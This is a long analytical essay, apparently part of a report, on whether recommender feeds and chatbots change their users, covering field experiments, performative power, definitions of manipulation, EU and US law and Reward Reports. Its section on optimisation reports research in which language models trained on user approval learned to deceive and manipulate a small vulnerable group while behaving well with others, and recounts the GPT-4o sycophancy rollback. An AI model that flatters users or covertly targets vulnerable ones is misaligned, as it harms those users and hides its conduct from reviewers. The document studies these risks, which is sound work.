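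We also can't learn much from these models about the incentive to change users, because most of them keep the user's tastes fixed. In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's comparison of related work, theirs is the only model listed that combines changing opinions with users who adapt, and its users defend the opinion they started with. A person who foresaw that three bicycle-repair videos would give them a lasting taste for the subject might refuse the first one or welcome it. To predict which, a model would need to include what they think of the person they would become.

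## What has been measured on real users and in trained chatbots

Only measurement can show whether real recommenders change their users, and by how much; models can show how a recommender might gain by doing so. People often confuse three claims that need different evidence. The first and most modest is that feeds affect the people who use them. The second is that optimising for engagement or approval selects for such effects. The third and strongest is that reinforcement learning with a long horizon makes this selection worse. Most experiments on real users test only the first claim.

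### Why scale matters

A recommender applies one policy to millions of people, whereas a friend may influence only one person, and someone else's friend may push the other way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten million people each move 5 degrees on a 100-degree scale of opinion, independently up or down. The moves nearly cancel, so the average typically shifts by about 5/√10,000,000 = 0.0016 degrees. If a shared policy moves everyone by only 1 degree in the same direction, the average shifts by 1 degree. A personalised feed does not push everyone the same way, but its pushes are related because they all come from optimising the same objective.

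A platform also learns from the results, and it can detect much smaller effects than outside researchers can. An experiment has about an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference, at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, if the difference is 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in the estimate. With *n* people in each of two groups, this means

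smallest reliably detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out people are on the scale. With 1,000 people in each group, the smallest reliably detectable difference is 0.125 SD. With five million in each group, it is 0.0018 SD, about 70 times smaller. A platform can therefore choose between versions based on effects on behaviour that are too small for an academic experiment with 1,000 people per group to detect reliably.

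Small average changes can matter at this scale. If support for a proposal rises from 50 to 51 per cent among ten million voters, 100,000 people have changed sides, and a tie has become a majority of 200,000 votes.

An average can also hide a small group of strongly affected people. An average shift of 1 degree among ten million users could mean that everyone moved by 1 degree, or that 200,000 people (2 per cent) moved by 50 degrees and nobody else moved. In an experiment with 1,000 people in each group, about 20 of those shown the feed would be susceptible. If the standard deviation is 25 degrees, the experiment can reliably detect only an average difference of 3.1 degrees or more, so it would usually miss their effect. Researchers who knew in advance who was susceptible could recruit more of them, but they seldom know.

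### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far a firm can move a population. Write z(u) for the data that describe person *u* under the current system, such as minutes spent on each subject. Write z_f(u) for what those data would be if the firm took action *f*, such as launching a new ranking model. The firm's performative power is

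P = the largest value, over all actions f open to the firm, of the average over people of E[ dist(z(u), z_f(u)) ]

where "dist" is whatever measure of distance the investigator chooses.

Suppose three users each watch 10 minutes of bicycle-repair videos a day. Under version A they would watch 12, 10 and 8 minutes, and under version B they would all watch 15. The average under A is still 10 minutes, but the average distance from current viewing is (2 + 0 + 2)/3, or about 1.3 minutes, because increases and decreases do not cancel. Under B the average distance is 5 minutes. If the platform has no other options, its performative power over this behaviour is 5 minutes a day, the larger of the two distances.

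A single experiment gives only a lower bound on performative power because it tests one of many possible actions. If it compares group averages, it gives only a lower bound even on that action's effect, since it would show no difference between version A and the current system. Gaining new actions, such as generating videos for particular users, can increase a platform's power but not reduce it.

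Hardt and colleagues use the measure to separate *learning*, which means fitting a model to people as they are, from *steering*, which means moving them towards behaviour that suits the firm. They prove that

error after learning ≤ lowest error achievable with steering + 4 × L × P

Here L is the most that the error can change when a person's data change by one unit. If L is 1, P is 0.02 and a feed that only learns has an average error of 0.30, steering cannot bring the error below 0.22. This limits the gain that Russell feared from making users more predictable. Hardt and colleagues count training on historical data as learning, but say that choosing a model by A/B testing can benefit from steering.

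In a simplified market model, a firm has the most power when it can personalise its decisions, because a single rule cannot push each person as far as they will go. Competition reduces this power, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes can have none. However, people in this model react rationally and leave whenever another service suits them better, so we can learn little about habits from it.

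Researchers can estimate a lower bound on a platform's power over viewing from existing data on where items appear on a page. If swapping the top two items reduces the chance that people view the item that was first by 10 percentage points, that power is at least 0.10, provided that what one person sees does not affect what another views. This covers only what people view today. Measuring power over opinions or preferences requires data on them, which usually means asking people.

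### Switching the algorithm off and on

In the best-known experiments, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election. One experiment ran for three months with more than 20,000 users on each platform, some of whom got a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. Others removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, or removed political advertisements. The chronological feed substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms. But *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises the effects of all four changes on political attitudes as "robust null effects".

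These null results are informative about the effects of the changes over those months because, by the formula above, 20,000 people in two equal groups are enough to detect a difference of about 0.04 SD. However, the participants had already used the algorithmic feed, often for years. Replacing it tests whether its effects wear off within three months, not whether it had any.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 24 per cent had been using the chronological feed. When people in this group switched to the algorithmic feed, an index of their views on policy and current events moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For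 example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological feed had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. The estimate for the same index was 0.02 SD, with a margin of error that allows a liberal shift of only about 0.03 SD, so the experiment was large enough to rule out a liberal shift of 0.12 SD.

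Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. The algorithm showed 20 per cent more conservative posts and 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed did. People who switched to it began following conservative activists, and their chronological feeds then contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. A user who later turns the algorithm off keeps following those accounts, so its influence persists, as it can through a lasting taste.

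The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but people who choose to avoid an algorithm may also react to it differently. Neither switch significantly affected party loyalty or affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and about the other one.

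Surveys of individuals can also miss changes in how groups of people interact. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) applies a model of online debate to the same experiment. The survey found no significant change in polarisation when people switched to the chronological feed, but in the model that feed consistently reduces the segregation of the debate as a whole.

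### Changing which posts people see

Switching an algorithm on or off changes many things at once, so altering one kind of content is a more direct approach. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that did this on X in 2024 without the company's cooperation. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed, and a language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Of the 1,256 people who completed the ten-day experiment, some had these posts moved far down their feeds, others had extra ones added, and control groups saw their usual feeds. The changes applied only during the last seven days.

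The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) reports feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The preprint compares each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while scrolling, but a survey after the experiment found no significant difference in these emotions.

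Each of these effects is smaller than the 2.8 to 3.3 degrees that the experiment could reliably detect, judging from its margins of error. A significant estimate from such a study is likely to be too large, because a smaller one would not have been significant. But the effects went in opposite directions, which makes it less likely that they arose purely by chance. The team also recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political, so the average X user would probably have changed less.

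In a later, longer test, Stray and colleagues randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or to one of five alternatives, for up to six months around the 2024 election. One alternative moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insulting ones down, and another added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 SD, including a fall of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's feelings about the two parties. They had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. The extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so people who also scrolled on their phones got a weaker treatment.

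In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site they built to resemble YouTube. An earlier version of the work, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), describes the method. Participants started with a video on gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. A "slanted" system offered mostly videos that agreed with the last one watched, and a "balanced" system offered an equal mix of views. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The slanted system changed what people watched but had little effect on what they thought.

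Liu and colleagues say that their design does not cover long-term exposure or especially susceptible groups, and does not rule out that YouTube radicalises users. Radicalisation that takes months would not appear in one session.

| Experiment | Length of treatment | Effect on attitudes | Smallest effect it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, chronological feed | 3 months | None found | About 0.04 SD |
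| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | 7 weeks | 0.12 SD | About 0.12 SD |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | 7 weeks | None found | About 0.06 SD |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 7 days | 2.1 and 2.5 degrees | About 3 degrees |
| Stray and colleagues | Up to 6 months | 0.03 SD | Under 0.04 SD |
| Liu and colleagues | About 23 minutes | None found | About 0.12 SD in each experiment |

The last column is a rough calculation from published margins of error where available. For the Facebook and Instagram study and the study by Liu and colleagues, it assumes two equal groups and does not adjust for people's earlier answers. Adjusting for those answers would allow an experiment to detect somewhat smaller effects.

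The null result from Liu and colleagues is therefore compatible with an effect several times as large as the one Stray and colleagues found. In general, these experiments rule out large and rapid changes in the average user's political attitudes. They do not rule out effects of a few hundredths of a standard deviation, effects that build up over years, or large effects on a few people. They also measure political attitudes almost exclusively, so they would not show whether a feed had made its users more interested in celebrity gossip.

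### A chatbot that argues in passing

Chatbots can argue with one person at a time, which might make them more persuasive than a feed. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this by building a chatbot service and paying 3,160 American voters to use it. After participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks later, some of the other participants had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

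The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues also measured the share of people who supported a payment of $1,500 a month, which the covert campaign moved by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. With its margin of error, the 1-point figure could be anywhere from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Among ten million people, that range runs from 160,000 moving the wrong way to 370,000 moving as intended.

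One reason for the small effect is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to discuss basic income. It brought the subject up in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of people in the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. But this does not fully explain the result, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 SD for people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. The passages on basic income were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in the covert group, compared with 212 in the open group.

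The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the open conversation, because participants answered the questions immediately afterwards. In a separate test by the same team, the chatbot gave a favourable view of social media to people who had been asked to discuss it. The effect was 0.17 SD at first and 0.10 SD three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at a similar rate, it would still be much larger than that of the covert campaign.

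People in the covert campaign group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. This offers some protection against a company that gives its chatbot a hidden instruction, but less against a system trained on users' reactions, because training would tend to remove whatever put users off. The chatbot in this experiment followed a fixed instruction and did not learn from its successes, so the result is evidence about whether a system can affect people, but not about whether optimisation selects for such effects.

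### Whether optimisation selects for these effects

Platforms select for strong reactions. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, the average post in the algorithmic feed had about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed. A 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* collected the feeds of 715 American users of X and surveyed their personal values, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容*, 2026). The algorithm favoured posts that conflicted with those values. In *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, Petrova (2026) reports that the researchers suggest this happens because people reply to posts they dislike, and the algorithm responds to the replies by showing more such posts.

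If this explanation is right, X's system was selecting posts partly because they annoyed people, as in the earlier example of a feed that gains clicks by making a user angry. The evidence is about a passing emotion, though, and does not show that anyone's values changed. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company had since adjusted the algorithm and cut such content by a factor of ten.

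Other findings suggest that divisive content does not always increase engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Removing hostile posts did not significantly change how long people spent on X, although a larger study might have found a small difference. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the less divisive feeds reduced active use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and of Reddit by 0.20 minutes, but increased active use of X by 0.32 minutes. A system that maximises engagement might therefore have chosen the less divisive feeds on X and rejected them on Facebook and Reddit.

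The clearest demonstration that optimisation can select for manipulation comes from chatbots trained on simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on user approval, such as a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to win approval through manipulation and deception. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

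Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an honest reply wins approval from 70 per cent of all users, while a manipulative one wins approval from 95 per cent of vulnerable users but only 20 per cent of the others. A chatbot would then win more approval by manipulating only the vulnerable users than by treating everyone the same way.

- **Honest with everyone:** 0.70
- **Manipulative with everyone:** 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.20 = 0.215
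- **Manipulative with vulnerable users only:** 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.705

Targeting raises average approval by only half a percentage point, but training still reinforces it if the model can tell users apart. The behaviour is also hard to find, since a reviewer who read 20 random conversations would see no manipulation about two times in three. Averages conceal this combination of a small group of strongly affected people and a large majority who notice nothing. The simulated recommender that learned to polarise its users also began by inferring what kind of user it was serving.

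Williams and Carroll's experiments used simulated users, so the results show what behavior training can produce when vulnerable users respond as the researchers specified, but not how many real people would respond that way.

A milder case reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users had complained that the new version was sycophantic, flattering them and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users seemed to like it in small A/B tests, and the company went ahead.

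In this incident, OpenAI selected a more flattering system because users approved of it, first in training and then in product testing. The company made several changes at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. No one measured whether the flattery changed what users believed or wanted, so the incident is stronger evidence that optimisation selects systems that please users than that it selects systems that change them.

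### Whether a longer horizon makes it worse

Most of the evidence that optimisation selects for influence comes from rewards that arrive quickly, such as a reply to an annoying post within minutes or a thumbs-up, which usually follows a single answer. This evidence does not depend on the system planning to change its users over weeks or months. The evidence that a longer horizon makes the problem worse consists of proofs and simulations, such as the bicycle-repair calculations and Krueger and colleagues' experiments with selection.

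None of these field experiments isolates the effect of the horizon, which is how many future rewards count. Gauthier and colleagues compared an algorithm with a chronological list, and the two differ in far more than their horizon. Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues changed the content but not the platforms' own training. The live test of SlateQ on YouTube came closer, because its two rankers differed mainly in their horizon, but Ie and colleagues reported engagement, not effects on users' tastes or opinions. Some evidence from platforms also points the other way. In Facebook's two-year test of weaker clickbait controls, for example, a longer horizon would have favoured keeping the controls.

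A platform could test the claim by repeating the SlateQ comparison for six months, surveying users before and after, and comparing how the two groups respond to the same random videos at the end. To detect a difference of 0.03 SD, the size of the effect that Stray and colleagues found, about 17,400 people in each group would need to complete the surveys. Each group would be nearly twice the size of Stray and colleagues' whole experiment, but a tiny share of a large video platform's audience.

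## When influence counts as manipulation, in research and in law

A trial like that could show that a feed had changed its users' tastes, but not that it had manipulated them. Teachers and friends also change what people want, and some software exists to do the same. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a reinforcement learning system that chooses the order of maths exercises. The system has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't change it. They find that existing definitions of manipulation draw on four features (incentive, intent, covertness and harm), but don't settle on one definition themselves.

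### Four features and one feed

Suppose a feed's training rewards viewing time over the next month. A new user watches videos on bicycle repair, cooking, football and jazz. People with a single strong interest watch more, so training produces a policy that gradually drops cooking, football and jazz. By summer the user watches almost nothing but bicycle repair, spends 20 minutes a day more on the feed than before, and is quite happy with it.

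In Carroll and colleagues' informal definition, a system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the system's reward in training. Narrowing does so here because the reward counts a whole month of viewing. If it counted only the current video, any narrowing would be a side effect. An incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may never act on its incentive, and an untrained system with random settings could, in principle, manipulate someone by luck.

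*Intent* separates accidents from systematic behaviour. If the feed had dropped cooking for a week while trying random options, it would have taken an action that earns more reward, but only by chance.

*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they do not. The bicycle enthusiast knows that software picks the videos, but probably not that it has been dropping subjects, or that its training rewarded a month of viewing. It is unclear which of these facts a person has to know for the influence not to be covert. Surveys are an unreliable way to measure awareness, because asking people whether a feed has narrowed their interests may prompt them to say yes.

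Some researchers treat covertness as central to manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. A company could try to escape that definition by telling users that it ranks videos to maximise viewing time, while its feed kept narrowing their interests as before.

Carroll and colleagues cite one definition of *harm* under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. Applying this definition to a feed requires comparing the feed with an alternative, which could be a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no app at all. Manipulation may be harmless. For example, making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases registrations, partly through inertia, and some people would call that a beneficial manipulation.

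Small changes to the feed produce different verdicts:

| Version of the feed | Incentive to narrow | Intent | Covert | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts a month of viewing | Yes | Yes, if training adapted to the effect on users | Yes | Disputed |
| Counts only the current video | No | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Drops subjects once, in a random test | Yes | No | Yes | Slight, if any |
| Counts a month, for a user who asked to specialise | Yes | Yes | No | Probably none |

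If manipulation is defined by its effect on people, the first two versions are equivalent, because the outcome for the user is the same. Only the first counts as manipulation if the definition requires intent. A definition based only on incentive and intent would also include the fourth version and the maths tutor.

### Whether a trained policy can intend anything

Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition doesn't require a mind, so a trained policy could intend to narrow someone's interests even though it has no wishes or beliefs. Some may object that talking about a policy's intentions shifts blame away from the people who built it. Carroll and colleagues respond that designers remain responsible for the system, and that the definition implies nothing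 about its moral status.

Researchers disagree about when we can understand a system that way. Hal Ashton, one of the paper's co-authors, has proposed a test modelled on criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The feed had other videos to show, it records what the user watches, and narrowing raises its reward. Foresight is harder to establish, because a policy trained by trial and error may contain no forecast that anyone can read.

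The adaptation test from *Discovering Agents* avoids this problem. A second copy of the feed could be trained on people whose interests stay broad whatever they watch. If that copy kept showing cooking, football and jazz, the original had dropped them because of the effect on its users. Intent in this sense means what training has adapted the policy to achieve. An outsider would find such a test hard to run, though, and researchers have not agreed on how much adaptation is enough.

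The standard for people may be lower. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that people can manipulate others without being aware of any intent to do so, if they pursue an aim and are reckless about the means. Engineers who reward a recommender for a month of viewing and never check what happens to users' interests come close to that description. In financial markets, manipulation has to be intentional under US law but not under UK rules.

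### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques if three conditions hold. The technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

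*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the Act's text was final, proposed interpreting "purposefully manipulative" through incentive, intent and covertness. It also warned against tying manipulation too closely to covertness. The Commission's guidelines from February 2025 accept that a system can fall under the ban even if no one meant it to manipulate people, for example because it learned to do so from human feedback. They exclude lawful persuasion, which works openly and respects people's choices.

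The narrowing feed would probably be legal under this article, because a contented bicycle enthusiast has not suffered significant harm. The case against a feed that kept a depressed teenager awake with videos about despair would be stronger, but an authority would still have to show that the feed had impaired the teenager's decisions.

The authority might also struggle to find out what the feed optimises. Providers of "high-risk" systems must document what their systems are designed to optimise, but ordinary recommenders are not on the high-risk list. National authorities can demand technical documents in an investigation, but only if the company has written them.

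### The Digital Services Act and TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to feeds more directly. Under Article 27, platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. A platform could list the signals its feed uses, such as likes and viewing history, without mentioning that training rewards viewing over a month. Article 38 also requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer an option that does not use profiling. That option restricts the personal data the system uses but not the reward it is trained on, and it may come too late for people whom the feed has already changed. In the 2023 experiment on X, switching the algorithm off did not reverse the shift in attitudes associated with switching it on.

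Articles 34 and 35 are the most demanding. They require very large platforms to assess how the design of their recommenders contributes to systemic risks, including risks to users' well-being, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The Commission does not have to prove that anyone intended harm. It can also order a platform to explain its algorithms and hand over data, so it could learn the reward, the horizon and the retraining schedule.

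The European Commission has used these articles against TikTok. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026), it objects to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. Its preliminary findings say TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. Kuaishou's retention system is rewarded when users return sooner, which a regulator may treat as a similar warning sign. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026).

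Further findings, issued on 6 November, concern something close to the narrowing feed. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules. They obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

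That is a reasonable way to show what a feed does, but not why it does it. The same narrowing could come from a reward that covers a month or one that covers a single video, and the remedies differ. Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users explicitly ask for. Viewing time can be part of the state, the reward, or both. If TikTok removed it from the state but kept it in the reward, the incentive to change users would remain.

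TikTok already uses "dispersion" models, which break up runs of similar videos. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines TikTok's 2025 risk report and finds that the company does not specify how much repetition the models permit. TikTok supports the report's risk rating partly with figures on videos removed for breaking the rules. Dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so those figures cannot show whether dispersion works.

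TikTok may hold better evidence. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, which revealed that the company had denied a control group of about 10 per cent of users changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022. Comparing the control group with other users could show how effective the changes were.

The findings against TikTok are preliminary. The company can still contest them, and calls the November ones "fundamentally inaccurate". If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of its annual worldwide revenue.

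Two proposals would go further. The KIDS Act, which the Commission introduced in September 2026, would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. The word "solely" could be a large loophole, since a platform might add one survey question to its score and change nothing else. The Digital Fairness Act followed in November. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Both still need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law.

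### American laws and lawsuits

California and New York passed laws on "addictive feeds" in 2024. Both define such a feed mainly by its use of information about the user or the user's device to select or rank posts, with exceptions such as searches. Platforms may not provide one to minors without a parent's consent. New York's ban takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. Her office proposed draft rules in September 2025.

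Neither state has to prove addiction, intent or harm. The laws restrict what information about the user can enter the agent's state, but not the reward the agent is trained to maximise. The definition could therefore cover a personalised feed that teaches algebra, but it would not cover a feed trained to keep teenagers watching for as long as possible if every teenager saw the same one.

NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged California's law as a restriction on free speech, but in September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block most of it. The constitutional question may depend partly on what a feed optimises. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's curation under its own content standards as protected expression. It left open whether this protection extends to feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave online.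 A feed trained purely on viewing time looks much like such a feed.

In lawsuits over injuries, courts have disagreed about whether a recommendation is the platform's own act. Federal law generally protects platforms from liability for other people's posts. In November 2023, a federal judge in California held that this protection barred claims about algorithms that promote addictive engagement, but let claims about inadequate parental controls proceed. In August 2024, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court ruled that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression, so the protection did not cover them. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case about the design of their apps. TikTok has also reached a settlement in Alabama, but EU officials said the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own case.

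| Rule | Actor | What someone must show | Access to the reward, horizon and retraining loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Provider or deployer | Manipulative technique, distorted decision, significant harm | On request, if records exist |
| DSA, Article 27 | Platform | Main parameters missing from the terms | Not necessarily |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Very large platform | Inadequate assessment or mitigation | Yes, if the Commission asks |
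| DSA, Article 38 | Very large platform | No option without profiling | Not needed |
| California and New York | Platform | Personalised feed for a minor without consent | Not needed |
| US injury lawsuits | Company | Faulty design that caused an injury | Possibly, through pre-trial disclosure |

All of these rules treat a company as the agent, so nobody has to decide whether a ranking policy has intentions. But none of them requires the company to keep one continuous record of the reward, the horizon and the retraining loop.

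### Reward Reports

Gilbert and colleagues designed Reward Reports to be a record of this kind. A report has six sections: system details, the intent of the optimisation, the system's relations with institutions and other interested parties, implementation, evaluation, and maintenance. For the narrowing feed, several entries would be informative:

- The statement of the system's goal includes the planning horizon, so the company would have to write "one month".
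- The list of performance metrics covers measures that designers use for tuning but leave out of the reward. At Kuaishou, it would include the seven-day retention by which the OneRec team judged their model.
- The entry on data flow covers how often the company retrains the system, and why.
- Oversight metrics are measures that the company monitors without rewarding. The number of subjects each user watches could be one.

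The company would also name events that require it to revise the report, such as that number falling below a set level, and log every change and the reason for it. In their policy paper, Gilbert and colleagues intend the reports to be used by regulators as well as designers, and to be started before a system is deployed.

The published examples are demonstrations. Gilbert and colleagues used public documents and help from Meta's team to write one for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. Other examples cover the film recommender MovieLens, a game-playing program and a traffic-control project. Gilbert and colleagues also maintain a public collection that others can contribute to.

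A company that writes its own report can omit what matters most. In its risk report, for example, TikTok names the dispersion models but leaves out how much repetition they allow. A regulator would therefore need to check a Reward Report against the training code and the results of the company's experiments. Publishing every detail could help people game the feed, which is one reason companies keep recommenders secret, but giving regulators a confidential version would largely avoid that problem.
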